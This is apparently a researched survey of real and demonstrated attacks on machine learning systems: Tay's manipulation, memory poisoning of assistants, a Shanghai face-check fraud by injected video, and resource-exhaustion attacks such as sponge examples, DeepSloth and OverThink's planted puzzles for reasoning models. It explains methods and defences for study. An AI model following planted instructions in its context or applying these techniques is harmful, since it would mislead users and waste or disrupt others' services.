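Lee wrote that Microsoft had implemented "a lot of filtering" and stress-tested Tay. Thomas found that the bot had a fixed response to Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, so at least one topic rule existed. Hammond soon proposed further measures, including a set of forbidden terms, a ban on learning from a single user, a ban on public statements based on newly learned material, and a human moderator.

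A list of forbidden terms would have caught many of the slurs and the reply about Gervais. But in an exchange described in New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened and Tay answered, "It was made up". A list would have missed this because no word in the answer is offensive. To catch it, a filter has to assess the reply together with the question. Microsoft's next English-language bot, Zo, refused to discuss politics, religion and other contentious topics, and left the conversation if the user persisted. This was safer, but it also shut out people with harmless questions about those topics.

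In Business Insider's *Here's why Microsoft's teen chatbot turned into a genocidal racist*, the technology analyst Azeem Azhar suggested moderating Tay by hand for the first few days. Checking 100 tweets a minute at five seconds each would have required more than eight people working without a break. Azhar accepted that this would slow the bot's replies.

With delayed learning, new messages do not affect public replies until someone has checked them. The developer collects the messages, removes abusive ones, trains a separate version of the model and tests it on provocative questions. In the example above, the developer would see the rise from 1% to 34% in this test, before any user saw the result. However, the bot no longer picks up new language within hours, which was part of Tay's appeal.

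A developer can also limit how much any user contributes. If the 500 insulting messages came from 20 accounts and the chatbot counted at most two from each, only 40 would remain, and the chance of the insult would be 50/1,040, or about 5%. The limit would be useless against 500 accounts that sent one message each, which is closer to what the users of a message board can organise. The developer would then need to cap whole groups, for example accounts that start sending the same phrase within minutes of each other. Such a cap may limit people who are all reacting to the same news.

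None of these limits on learning would have stopped the repeat command, because it did not rely on learning. Microsoft would have had to remove the command or filter its output.

Hammond thought his list would only make Tay appear smarter. He wanted the bot to recognise when someone was manipulating it, and to name the source of newly learned "facts" in its public tweets to shame the culprits. Being named might have deterred some people, but users already boasting about their results on 4chan could have taken it as a reward.

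### Assistants in 2025 and 2026

Assistants based on large language models usually run with fixed parameters, so a crowd can't change the model for everyone within a day the way Tay's users supposedly did. Developers may train a later version on users' conversations, and abusive material can get in if they don't screen it out, but they have time to test the new version before release.

An attacker can work more quickly through the context, the text a model reads before it writes each reply. The context includes the current conversation and, in many assistants, notes saved from earlier ones. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* describes how an attacker can persistently change an assistant's behaviour by planting instructions in its memory or in a conversation thread it will read again. Other people's assistants are unaffected if the memory belongs to a single account. If several people share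 the memory or the thread, one person's text can influence the replies the others receive, which is the failure ATLAS attributes to Tay. The owner can undo the change by deleting the planted text, without retraining the model.

A public chatbot can also repeat abuse without storing anything. When a Twitter user claimed that Jews were behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, Tay answered "Okay" and repeated the claim, according to Reuters. A model with fixed parameters can do the same if it follows the wording of the message it is answering, so its developer still has to check what it posts.

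## Tax fraud through a face recognition login in China

In January 2021, prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou district announced that they had prosecuted two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, for deceiving a government face recognition system. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, a criminal group turned strangers' photographs into videos and used them to pass a tax platform's identity check. A shell company then issued false invoices with a face value of 500 million yuan (US$76.2 million). ATLAS lists the case as an incident under the name "Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System", according to PromptRiskDB's *Consumer Hardware*.

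### How a remote face check works

A clerk at a counter can look at both the customer and the identity card, but an online service has to determine from only a phone video whose face it shows and whether that person is really in front of the camera. *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes a popular design in which the phone takes the pictures or video and a trusted server verifies them. *Biometric Authentication Under Threat* (Chen, Ma and Ma, 2019), by three researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, divides the process into collection, preprocessing, liveness detection and feature matching.

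Feature matching compares the face in the video with a stored photograph. Typically, a model converts each face into a feature vector, and two pictures of the same person give vectors that point in nearly the same direction. The server can compare the directions with the cosine formula from the proposed defence for translation services and accept the face if the result reaches a threshold such as 0.60. The right person might score 0.82 and a stranger 0.15.

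A printed photograph of the right person might also score 0.82, so the server needs a liveness test as well. SecurityBrief US describes systems that ask the user to make certain movements and then analyse the images and motion for signs of spoofing. The whole decision is then

accept if match(v, b) ≥ t<sub>1</sub> and live(v) ≥ t<sub>2</sub>

where v is the video, and t<sub>1</sub> and t<sub>2</sub> are the two thresholds. The video is the server's only evidence about who is holding the phone. Both tests examine what it shows, and neither establishes that it came from the camera.

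### From bought photographs to false invoices

The South China Morning Post based its account on a 30 March 2021 report in the state-run Xinhua Daily Telegraph. The group bought personal information and high-definition photographs on an online black market. *Investigation Reveals Your Face Worth Just 7 Cents to Scammers in China* (Chen, 2020) reports that vendors on major shopping sites sold face data for as little as 0.5 yuan. Some bundles included photographs of people holding their identity cards, along with their bank account and telephone numbers.

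The group then used an app to make the faces in the photographs appear to nod, shake, blink and open their mouths. Vumetric's *Pair accused of turning photos into vids* (2021), a summary of a report by The Register, describes the app as widely available. The group used a specially prepared phone for the check. One suspect said that the phone's camera did not start, and that the platform received the finished video instead and accepted that the suspect was in front of the camera.

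China's tax authority uses invoices to track payments and detect evasion, according to The Star's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* (2021). A company that buys a false invoice can claim an expense it never had. If its profits are taxed at 25%, a false expense of 100,000 yuan saves it 25,000 yuan, so it has a reason to pay the issuer a fee.

Zhu reports in *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou* that two people received jail sentences and fines of up to 70,000 yuan (about $10,800) for forging facial identification to issue false invoices worth more than 500 million yuan.

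### Where the accounts differ

The sources differ most on how much money the group made. According to AVID, which reproduces the ATLAS summary, the two individuals were able to "fraudulently collect $77 million". That figure appears to be the face value of the invoices rather than the group's income, because the issuer of an invoice for nonexistent goods earns only a fee. The South China Morning Post reported that the group made "millions of yuan", which would fit a fee of a few percent, since 1% of the 500 million yuan face value is 5 million yuan.

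The face value doesn't show how much the state lost either. At the 25% rate in the example above, the state would have lost 125 million yuan in tax on profits if every buyer had deducted the full amount without being caught. The actual loss depends on how many buyers used their invoices and how much tax the authorities later recovered.

Accounts also disagree about what the two convicted people did. In the ATLAS summary and ID Tech's *Fraudsters Use Deepfake Biometrics to Hack China's Taxation System*, they set up the shell company themselves. But *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* (Yuan, 2021), a Xinmin Evening News report on a briefing by the Hongkou prosecutors, describes the face forgers as suppliers. They got the invoice fraudsters past the check and did the same for other clients, who wanted to get into apps for government services, security, payments and shopping. The forgers were convicted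 of infringing citizens' personal information.

Yuan's version is more likely, because it comes from the prosecutors' briefing and explains the charge. A fine of at most 70,000 yuan would also be very small for people who had run a 500 million yuan invoice business. Neither Yuan nor Zhu names the defendants, but the district and the method match the case against Wu and Zhou. Zhu's report also matches it on the sum and the number of people. If the two defendants were suppliers, more people took part in the fraud than the "two individuals" in the ATLAS summary.

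The prosecutors said that Wu and Zhou had been active since 2018. This is consistent with *Hitting back at hack attacks* (2023), an article from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, which describes a 2020 case that had gone on for two years. The ATLAS date of 1 January 2020 is probably a placeholder for the year. The sources differ on who operated the face check. The South China Morning Post describes a platform of the State Taxation Administration, a national body, while AVID names the Shanghai tax office's own service.

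MITRE's first version of the ATLAS entry described a general type of attack on face recognition. It cited no source and mentioned no tax system, date or sum. AVID credits the case to a security team at Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay, which would have known of such frauds from its own business. Some steps in the later version, such as registering new accounts in the victims' names, may therefore come from that general description and not from the Shanghai investigation. The suspect's statement independently supports the main step, replacing the camera's feed.

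### Why the attack needed no mathematics

The matching model may have worked as intended, because the video showed the face of the person on file and should have received a high similarity score. The fraudsters didn't need a surrogate model or any knowledge of the weights, whereas the researchers who bypassed Cylance's classifier had to find out which changes to a file would raise its score.

The liveness test wrongly accepted an animated photograph as a live person. A better test might have detected unnatural skin or movement. But no analysis of the face alone can reliably detect a genuine recording of the victim nodding and blinking, because the video is false only in being presented as live.

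Specialists distinguish injection, which replaces the camera's feed, from a presentation attack, in which someone holds a photograph, screen or mask in front of a working camera (Mobile ID World, *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC*). In Wenzhou, local government employees used printed masks of absent colleagues' faces to clock in for them, according to the OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025). That was a presentation attack, because the attendance camera was recording what was in front of it.

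In two other cases in the MITRE ATLAS data, identity checks failed at different points. In the first, an American fraudster obtained fake driver's licences that combined stolen identities with photographs of himself in wigs. The identity service ID.me correctly matched his selfies to those photographs, and some of his claims for unemployment benefits in California went forward. In the second, MITRE's own red team attacked the model behind a commercial face identification service. The team trained a proxy model on public data, used it to design a visual pattern, and placed a printed copy in front of a camera. The service then mistook one person for another.

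| Case | What the system received | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax platform | A prepared video of the victim | The server assumed that the video came from the camera |
| Wenzhou attendance camera | A real recording of a printed mask | The system accepted the mask as a face |
| ID.me | The fraudster's own face and a forged licence | The system accepted the forged licence as a reference |
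| MITRE's red team | A real recording with a printed pattern in it | The model identified the wrong person |

AVID files the Shanghai case under "adversarial example", a term for an input designed to exploit a model's errors. The term fits MITRE's exercise better. The Shanghai case still belongs under integrity, because the platform misidentified who was using it.

### A commercial service for criminals

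This case meets the three tests for an attack more clearly than any earlier case. A government relied on the system, a criminal conviction establishes intent, and the false invoices caused harm, though nobody has published a reliable figure for the loss. The fraudsters also misused the identities of strangers who didn't know about it.

Yuan's description of the forgers' other clients suggests an established trade, and a police case from Anhui province supports this. Xinhua's *多地现“变脸”诈骗案* (2022), a report on face-changing fraud in several places, describes a group that police in Hefei broke up in April 2021. The group turned photographs into moving faces for customers who wanted to register phone cards. Officers found more than ten gigabytes of face data on the suspects' computers, with photographs of faces and identity cards sorted into folders. One suspect said a video cost only 2 to 10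 yuan.

At these prices, a fraudster can afford many failures. If one video in 100 worked and each cost 10 yuan, a successful login would cost 1,000 yuan in videos. A login that lets someone issue false invoices can be worth far more. The reported cases show that the method worked, but not how many attempts it took.

### Checking the camera, the phone and the person

A trusted camera addresses the assumption that failed in Shanghai. In one possible design, a protected chip holds a secret key k, and the server sends a fresh random number n with each request. The chip returns the video with

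signature = Sign<sub>k</sub>(v, n)

which the server can verify without knowing k. If someone substitutes another video, the signature no longer fits. An old recording fails too, because the chip signed it with a different n. The liveness test is still necessary, since a trusted camera will faithfully record and sign a video playing on another screen.

Industry has been working on this approach. *安全摄像头的探索与实践* (Zhang 2024), a presentation on the development of secure cameras, proposes them specifically as a defence against deepfakes injected as a real-time video stream. Zhang spoke for IIFAA, an identity alliance that Ant Group founded in 2015 with Alibaba, Huawei and others. According to the presentation, more than 1.6 billion phones support the alliance's identity standards, but that figure covers fingerprint and face authentication in general, so it does not show how many phones have a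 secure camera. Services that require a secure camera would exclude customers with older phones.

Device checks are easier to introduce. According to MITRE's first entry, the attackers had modified the phone's operating system so that apps received the prepared video instead of the camera feed. An app can check for signs of such changes and stop if it finds them. However, the phone belongs to the attacker, who can try to tamper with the check too. A check that relies on protected hardware is harder to fake than one that runs entirely in software.

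Unpredictable prompts make prepared videos less useful. If a service asks for three of four movements in random order, there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible sequences, and a prepared video matches only one. A fraudster with one video and five attempts would have about a 19% chance of success (1 − (23/24)<sup>5</sup>). This protection largely disappears when software can put the victim's face on a live performer, who can follow the prompts.

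A second factor, such as a password or a code sent to the customer's phone, doesn't depend on the video. Experts cited in Xinhuanet's *Beware! Waving your hands in pictures may result in fingerprint theft* (2019) recommended combining face checks with other authentication more than a year before the Shanghai prosecutions became public. One of them, Deng Huijie of Singapore Management University, said that in a test, photographs from the internet had unlocked the face recognition of 70% of users. He also warned that nodding and blinking did not make a check safe.

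However, the second factor has to be independent of the first. If a fraudster opens a new account in a stranger's name, the service has no earlier password to check, and it may send its code to a number the fraudster provided. The Hefei group's customers used forged faces to register phone cards, so a criminal could control even a phone number in the victim's name. A code helps much more if it goes to a number the real person gave the authorities before the fraud began.

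### Injected video by 2025

Court cases show that criminals continued to deceive face checks. A man in Nanjing bought the personal data of 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software to get into 23 accounts on a financial platform, according to the OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025). He stole 15,996 yuan and was sentenced to four and a half years in prison. It is unclear from the OECD page's AI-generated summary whether he replaced the camera's feed or showed the altered face to a working camera.

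In June 2025 China's Supreme People's Court published a set of illustrative cases on personal data. Cao (2025) reports in *Personal data breach made criminal offense* that one concerned a man surnamed Xu, who began buying face images of about 130 people in June 2021 and also acquired software. Courts choose such cases to guide judges, so their number is weak evidence of how common the crime is.

The Hongkou prosecutors reported receiving 50 cases of infringing personal information, involving 104 people, from 2019 to the autumn of 2021. They charged 80 people in 38 of those cases. Most of these cases can't simply be added to the total for face fraud, because the category also includes the sale of ordinary customer data. Yuan describes defeating face recognition as a new type of case within this category.

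Companies that sell identity checks make stronger claims. When ATLAS published a case study from the British firm iProov, the firm's chief scientific officer, Andrew Newell, spoke of an "explosion in attack vectors" over the previous 12 months. In the exercise it described, iProov's red team injected face-swapped video into the process customers use to open accounts on their phones. Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, notes that this took place in a test environment. The exercise is evidence that the weakness persisted, but it doesn't establish how often criminals exploited it. iProov also has a commercial interest in the threat.

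To measure how common injected video is, a regulator would need the number of confirmed attempts and the total number of remote face checks in the same period. The resulting rate would still leave out frauds that nobody noticed, and it could rise because a service had improved its detection, even if attacks had not become more common.

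## Exhausting the resources of small devices and cloud services

The tax fraudsters in Shanghai needed the platform's face check to keep running, whereas an attack on availability makes a system too slow or costly to use, or stops it altogether. There appears to be no public record of such an attack using up the processing power or batteries of internet-connected devices that run machine learning, such as cameras and sensors, despite a claim that this has already happened. Attackers have flooded devices with traffic and used devices to flood others, but neither requires a model. Researchers developed the attacks that exploit a model's own computation.

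### What happened to the devices

In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker typically sends a system more traffic than it can handle. A distributed attack uses many machines, so the victim can't stop it by blocking one sender. *Turning Internet of Things(IoT) into Internet of Vulnerabilities (IoV)* (2017) cites news reports from 2016 that such an attack had cut off the heating in Finnish apartments. However, a flood of traffic can disable a heating controller whether or not it contains a machine learning model.

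In the better-known Mirai attack of October 2016, the attackers used the devices as tools. The Mirai malware searched the internet for routers, cameras and other devices with default passwords or outdated software, according to *How To Mitigate And Defend Against DDoS Attacks In IoT Devices* (2025). Each infected device joined a botnet, a network of machines controlled by a remote operator. The botnet then flooded Dyn, a company that translated website names into numerical addresses, with traffic. Twitter, Netflix, GitHub and other sites became unreachable for several hours.

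Accounts of the botnet's size vary widely. *Machine Learning DDoS Detection for Consumer Internet of Things Devices* (2018) puts it at 100,000 devices, mostly security cameras, while the 2025 account mentions millions of affected devices and a peak of 1.2 terabits per second. To reach that peak, each device would have had to send 12 megabits per second if there were 100,000 of them, or 1.2 megabits per second if there were a million. Home connections can manage either rate, so the peak is consistent with either figure. The larger figure may include devices that Mirai infected but did not use against Dyn.

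Sending a flood of traffic also drains the device that sends it. Tushir, Sehgal and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of DoS Attacks on Resource-constrained IoT Devices*, ran Mirai in a test environment and found that a compromised device sending one common type of flood used 38.44% more energy than usual. The extra energy went into sending traffic, and the device didn't need to run a model.

In research on Mirai, machine learning appears mainly as a defence. The 2018 paper trained classifiers to recognise botnet traffic in a simulated home network, with an accuracy above 0.999. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling Attacks in Machine Learning-based IoT Ecosystems*, also mention Mirai while explaining how models can identify devices on a network. They list six main types of attack on models in connected devices, and resource exhaustion is not among them, though a reader could easily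 mistake Mirai for an attack on machine learning because it appears in their survey. The well-known real case they give is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which they place outside the field of connected devices.

Ordinary software flaws are another possible source of the claim. In *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) examined 854 collections of machine learning software. They found that the most frequent vulnerabilities were denial-of-service flaws and buffer overflows, in which a program writes beyond its allotted memory. They treat floods and botnets as traditional threats, which machine learning systems share with other software.

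A more recent flaw of this kind affected Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Zero Day Initiative's *Microsoft Azure Machine Learning Environments Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2025) reports that certain software stores had predictable names, which let an outsider deny service to a customer's machine learning workspace. An attacker could have exploited the flaw without sending any input to a model. The advisory rates its severity at 3.7 out of 10 and says Microsoft has fixed it.

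MITRE's early case list includes an exercise on a Microsoft product for running AI "at the edge", meaning on or near the devices that collect the data. The red team gradually altered an image until the model misclassified it, so this is a case of evasion.

### Why inputs of the same size differ in cost

Attacks on models' own computation began with sponge examples, inputs designed to require as much work as possible to process. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) started from the observation that two inputs of the same size can require very different amounts of work from a model.

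Language models do more work on some inputs than on others mainly because the amount of work depends on the number of tokens. A tokenizer splits text into tokens using a fixed dictionary of common words and word parts. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of "Athazagoraphobia", which has 16 letters and becomes four tokens. With one letter mistyped, it becomes seven, because the tokenizer can no longer match the longer parts. In the worst case, every character becomes a separate token.

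The length of the output matters even more. A translation model of the kind they studied writes one token at a time, and each step depends on all the input tokens. The work therefore grows roughly as

work ∝ n<sub>in</sub> × n<sub>out</sub>

where n<sub>in</sub> and n<sub>out</sub> are the numbers of input and output tokens. A sentence with 10 tokens and a translation of 12 gives a product of 120. If an attacker finds a text of the same length that splits into 30 tokens and leads the model to write 200, the product is 6,000, or 50 times as much. The model stops only when it produces a token that marks the end of the sentence, so a confusing input can keep it writing for a long time.

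Image models usually resize every picture to the same dimensions and give an output of fixed length, so this route is closed. They can still differ in how many zeros they compute along the way. Many neural networks pass their intermediate values through the function

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

which turns every negative value into zero. Some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero and by compressing the zeros when they move data. The saving on data is important because, in the figures the researchers used, fetching a value from main memory takes 1,950 picojoules and multiplying two values takes 3.7. An input that leaves fewer zeros takes away part of the saving.

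### The search for sponge examples

Shumailov and colleagues found most of their inputs with a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely based on breeding. It starts with a pool of random inputs and measures how much computation each one requires. It keeps the most demanding tenth, combines parts of them into new inputs, makes some random changes and measures again. An attacker with white-box access can estimate the computation from the model's operations, while an outsider can use the response time instead.

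The table compares sponge examples with natural text of the same size. The researchers ran the models on a graphics processor and had white-box access.

| Task | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge example | Time, sponge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar | 1.9 times | 2.1 times | 1.3 times |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 13.5 times | 26.6 times | 20.6 times |
| English to French (2014 task) | 2.7 times | 4.3 times | 3.9 times |
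| English to German (2018 task) | 1.4 times | 30.8 times | 26.5 times |
| English to Russian (2019 task) | 2.8 times | 26.4 times | 22.9 times |

Random text already took a lot of computation to process, since few of its words are in the tokenizer's vocabulary. The search added almost no computation for judging grammar but an enormous amount for translation into German, probably because it found inputs that produced very long outputs.

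Image models were much harder to exhaust. Sponge examples raised their energy use by only 1% to 3% compared with natural images, and only in a simulation of a chip that skips zeros. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) describes simpler attacks on image models that have a similarly small effect but take a fraction of the computing time to prepare.

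An attacker who can't query the target can try sponge examples made for another model. When Shumailov and colleagues used inputs made for one translation model on three others, energy use on a graphics processor rose to between 1.8 and 2.8 times the normal level. The white-box attack on the original model had reached 41 times the normal level in the same tests. The weaknesses carry over, as they did between the translation services and their copies, but the attack loses much of its effect.

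### The test on Microsoft's translator

The researchers also attacked a live commercial service, Microsoft's Azure Translator, without knowing how it was designed. They limited every input to 50 characters, although the service accepted up to 10,000, and used the response time to guide their search for slower inputs. Natural text took 1 millisecond on average. After 50 rounds, the worst inputs took up to 6 seconds, or 6,000 times as long, and some of the translations ran to thousands of characters. The researchers repeated the search four times with similar success.

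The factor of 6,000 does not account for the queries needed to find these inputs. Each search used a pool of 500 inputs over 50 rounds, so four searches come to about 100,000 queries, and the researchers put their total at around 200,000 including tests. Slow inputs became fast when the researchers sent them again, which they attributed to Azure storing earlier translations, so an attacker would have to keep finding new ones.

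They also slowed down only their own requests. They paid for the service, sent one request at a time and worked at night in the data centre's time zone to limit the burden. They didn't test whether other customers had to wait. They had no way to measure the energy Azure used, so they extrapolated from their own machines to estimate that it rose by a factor in the thousands. The test targeted a deployed model, but it had no hostile intent and produced no evidence of harm. After they told Microsoft about the problem, they and Microsoft added sponge examples to the catalogue that became ATLAS.

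### DeepSloth and networks that stop early

Some image classifiers save work by stopping as soon as they are confident. Such a network has several exits, each of which makes its own prediction partway through the computation. It stops at the first exit i for which

max<sub>j</sub> F<sub>i</sub><sup>(j)</sup>(x) ≥ T<sub>i</sub>

where F<sub>i</sub><sup>(j)</sup>(x) is the probability that exit i gives to class j, and T<sub>i</sub> is a threshold the developer chooses. (Some designs use a related measure of uncertainty.) A typical photograph of a dog may leave at the first exit, while a blurry one goes through the whole network.

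Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, found that ordinary evasion attacks don't slow these networks down and often speed them up, because they produce wrong predictions with high confidence, which makes the network stop early. Their own attack, DeepSloth, makes small changes to an image that push every exit towards giving all classes the same probability, for example 10% each when there are ten classes. No exit then reaches the confidence threshold for stopping.

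An efficacy score measures how early images leave a network. It is close to 1 if most leave very early and 0 if none do. DeepSloth lowered one network's score from 0.77 to 0.01. It also cut the network's accuracy from 89% to 13%, but a variant that tried to preserve the right answers left accuracy at 81% and the score at 0.02. Under that variant, a user would notice few extra mistakes, while the owner's hardware would run nearly the full computation every time.

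Early exits are especially useful when a developer splits a model between a small device and the cloud. The device runs the layers up to the first exit and sends an image on only if it isn't confident. Hong and colleagues estimated that the trip to a nearby data centre and back takes about 11 milliseconds. If the device sends a share p of its images, the average delay from these trips is

delay ≈ p × 11 ms

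| Set of test images | Share sent, normal | Average delay, normal | Share sent, DeepSloth | Average delay, DeepSloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 5% | 0.5 ms | 96% | about 11 ms |
| Tiny ImageNet (harder) | 67% | 7.4 ms | 99.97% | about 11 ms |

The range of 1.5 to 5 times in the paper's summary is the ratio of the delay added for the victim to the time the attacker spent preparing each image. Preparation took about 2 milliseconds per image on a powerful graphics processor. The attack added about 10.5 milliseconds for the easier images and 3.6 for the harder ones, or roughly 5 and 2 times the preparation time. The range is easy to mistake for the growth in the victim's own delay, which was about 22-fold for the easier images, from 0.5 to 11 milliseconds, and about 1.5-fold for the harder ones.

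That is a small effect compared with the translator test, and the attacker also has to get the altered images into the system, for instance by taking over the camera. An attacker who controls the camera can usually do more harm than adding a 10-millisecond delay. Hong and colleagues looked for a single change that an attacker could add to any image, to avoid preparing each one separately, but it lowered efficacy by only 3% to 21%. The attack also worked less well without white-box access. Images prepared on a surrogate with a different design lowered the victim's score from 0.77 to 0.63.

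### What the attacks could do to a battery

None of these experiments measured how long a device lasts, but a calculation gives some idea. Suppose a device has a battery of 10 watt-hours, or 36,000 joules. On standby it uses 1,728 joules a day (20 milliwatts). It runs its model every 10 seconds, or 8,640 times a day, and each run takes 0.2 joules, which adds another 1,728 joules. If a share f of the inputs costs k times the usual energy, then

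battery life in days = 36,000 / (1,728 + 1,728 × (1 + f(k − 1)))

| Situation | Battery life |
|---|---|
| No attack | 10.4 days |
| Every input costs 3% more, the top of the range for image models | 10.3 days |
| 1% of inputs cost 30 times as much | 9.1 days |
| 10% of inputs cost 30 times as much | 4.3 days |
| Every input costs 30 times as much | 16 hours |

The factor of 30 comes from translation models on a graphics processor, so a device that only classifies images is closer to the second row. A device that takes part in a flooding attack and uses 38.44% more energy throughout would last 7.5 days. Under these assumptions, ordinary malware like Mirai is a greater threat to an image-recognition camera than sponge examples are.

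The attacker in the last row has to supply every input the device sees, unless the model already wastes energy. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, showed in laboratory experiments how to make a model wasteful during training. An attacker who controls a few of the model's updates, for example because the owner has outsourced the training, can increase the energy the model uses on every later input. They found that the attack could almost cancel the energy savings from specialised chips, and that repairing the model might cost more than most users could afford. In later laboratory work, *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) applies sponge poisoning to models on small devices, and *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) extends sponge examples to spiking networks, which process brief pulses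 and are meant to use very little power.

### Microsoft's exercise on an internal Azure service

A model can also cause a loss of service through its decisions, without any extra computation. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) gives the example of images that make a self-driving car stop at once. The stopped car then blocks the motorway.

Microsoft's exercise seems to have been of this type. Its Azure red team and its Trustworthy Machine Learning group set out to disrupt an internal Azure service. According to MITRE's early case list, they first gathered information about the model, then used a valid account to find the model file and the training data they needed. They used these to search offline for inputs that the model would misjudge, then sent those inputs to the running service through an exposed interface, which helped them achieve their goal.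 According to AVID's version of the record, they also copied data out of the system.

With the model file, the team would not have needed a surrogate. Neither record identifies the service or shows what its model was used to decide, how long the disruption lasted, or how many people it affected.

A model that allocates computing resources would be an obvious target for such an attack. Suppose a model predicts how many processor cores each new program will need and assigns programs to shared machines accordingly. An attacker submits 16 programs that appear to need two cores each but use eight. The model puts them all on one machine with 32 cores, where they try to use 128, and every other program on the machine slows down. This is evasion, because the attacker made the model underestimate a number, but the result is a loss of availability.

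Hyrum Anderson, who worked in the group that reported the exercise, discussed the lessons of a red-team engagement at Microsoft in a 2021 conference talk, *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*. He concludes in the abstract that access control and permissions remain the most significant protection for machine learning systems. The published steps of the Azure exercise fit this conclusion well. Without an account that could reach the model and its data, the team would have had to develop its inputs by querying the live service, where the owner could have noticed. But tighter permissions also make work harder for the engineers who maintain a model, because they need the same files to diagnose its failures.

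### Limits on time, energy and queries

Many services limit how many queries a customer can send, but this does little against sponge examples. Suppose an account sends 100 queries in a minute, the most it is allowed. If each query takes 1 millisecond, they use a tenth of a second of processing in total. If each takes 6 seconds, the total is 600 seconds, enough to keep ten processors busy for the whole minute, assuming the delay is all computation.

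Shumailov and colleagues propose limiting the time or energy each query can use. Before release, the owner measures how much natural inputs need and sets a cut-off. If an input exceeds it, the service stops processing that input and returns an error. If a normal query takes 1 millisecond and the cut-off is 50 milliseconds, an attacker can make a query take at most 50 times as long as normal, rather than 6,000 times.

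The cut-off also blocks some honest customers. If the owner sets it so that 99.9% of natural inputs pass, a service with 10 million legitimate queries a day will reject 10,000 of them. Texts full of misspellings, rare names or technical terms will be rejected more often because they need more tokens. A more generous cut-off rejects fewer legitimate queries but lets the attacker waste more resources. A limit on output length has similar effects, although a translation service could reasonably refuse to turn 50 characters into several thousand.

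An owner can also limit the processing time each account uses. If the limit were one second per minute, an ordinary customer could send 1,000 short queries in that minute, while a single sponge example would use up the whole second. Customers with long documents would have to wait or pay more, and an attacker could get more processing time by using many accounts.

Hong and colleagues tried training networks with early exits on images altered by DeepSloth. This raised a network's efficacy under attack from 0.01 to 0.44, but lowered its accuracy on normal images from 89% to 72%. Few owners would accept that many extra mistakes to guard against an attack nobody has seen in the field. The researchers suggested flagging users whose images skip the early exits unusually often. This would not change the model, but it would also flag people whose images are just difficult to classify.

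An error message does not help a system that has to react in real time. Shumailov and colleagues recommend designing such systems for the slowest possible case and giving a self-driving car a fallback, such as slowing to a stop in its lane. Designing for the slowest case requires buying capacity that is usually idle, and an attacker who can trigger the fallback at will can use it to block the road.

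### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each token takes another round of computation, and an attacker can lengthen the output of a reasoning model much more than that of a translation model, because users expect a translation to be about as long as the original, while the amount of reasoning a question needs is hard to predict.

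In *OverThink*, a paper from February 2025, Kumar, Roh and colleagues hid unrelated puzzles in web pages and other texts that a model consults to answer a question. The models worked on the puzzles too, but still gave the user an appropriate answer. The researchers experimented on models including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 and reported slowdowns of up to 18 times on one set of questions and 46 times on another. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures don't describe current services.

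If a question normally takes 500 tokens of reasoning, a factor of 46 raises this to 23,000. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the cost goes from half a cent to 23 cents. The attacker doesn't pay this, because the query comes from an innocent user whose application reads the altered page. A limit on queries per account would therefore restrict that user instead of the attacker.

A cap on reasoning works like the cut-off for translations but is harder to set. With a cap of 5,000 tokens, an attack can make the model use at most ten times the normal number of reasoning tokens, but any legitimate question that needs more reasoning gets a worse answer or none. Filtering the retrieved texts before the model reads them would not limit the reasoning available for hard questions, but the filter also takes computation and may discard a page that the user needed.

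## How far the recorded cases represent real attacks

Researchers made the known sponge examples, and many of the other cases described so far were also demonstrations. Real attacks on machine learning models may be rare, or they may be common but seldom become public. Researchers have tried to find out which by collecting recorded attacks, examining what attackers do to products in use, and comparing the risk with the cost of protection.

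### Counting attacks

Tidjon and Khomh collected 89 attack scenarios that they call "real-world". Fifteen came from ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reports about AI failures) and 14 from research papers. (They give the last figure as 13 in one place, but only 14 brings the total to 89.) They concluded that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a type of model widely used for images, were the most common target, with 11 scenarios. They also concluded that the most targeted stages of a model's life were testing, inference (running the finished model on new inputs), training and data collection.

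The 60 database entries are the weakest part of the collection. Tidjon and Khomh used a program to search entries from 2018 to 2022 for the word "attack". Only 13 of the 60 involved a known attack technique, and merging similar records left eight. Their detailed table therefore covers 37 scenarios, not 89.

Several of the eight were not attacks on a machine learning model. One is the theft of $50 million from the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on a blockchain. Tidjon and Khomh identify no model in that case. In another, a military drone in Libya may have attacked soldiers without human control, so any machine learning was part of the weapon. In a third, fraudsters used a voice cloned with machine learning in a $35 million bank theft.

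The table also counts the experiment on Google, Bing and Systran twice, once from ATLAS and once from the paper by Wallace and colleagues. When a source didn't name a model, Tidjon and Khomh searched the web for the case or a similar attack. They assigned a specific type of neural network to the VirusTotal uploads, although nobody has shown that the uploads affected any model. The Libyan drone is one of the 11 CNN scenarios.

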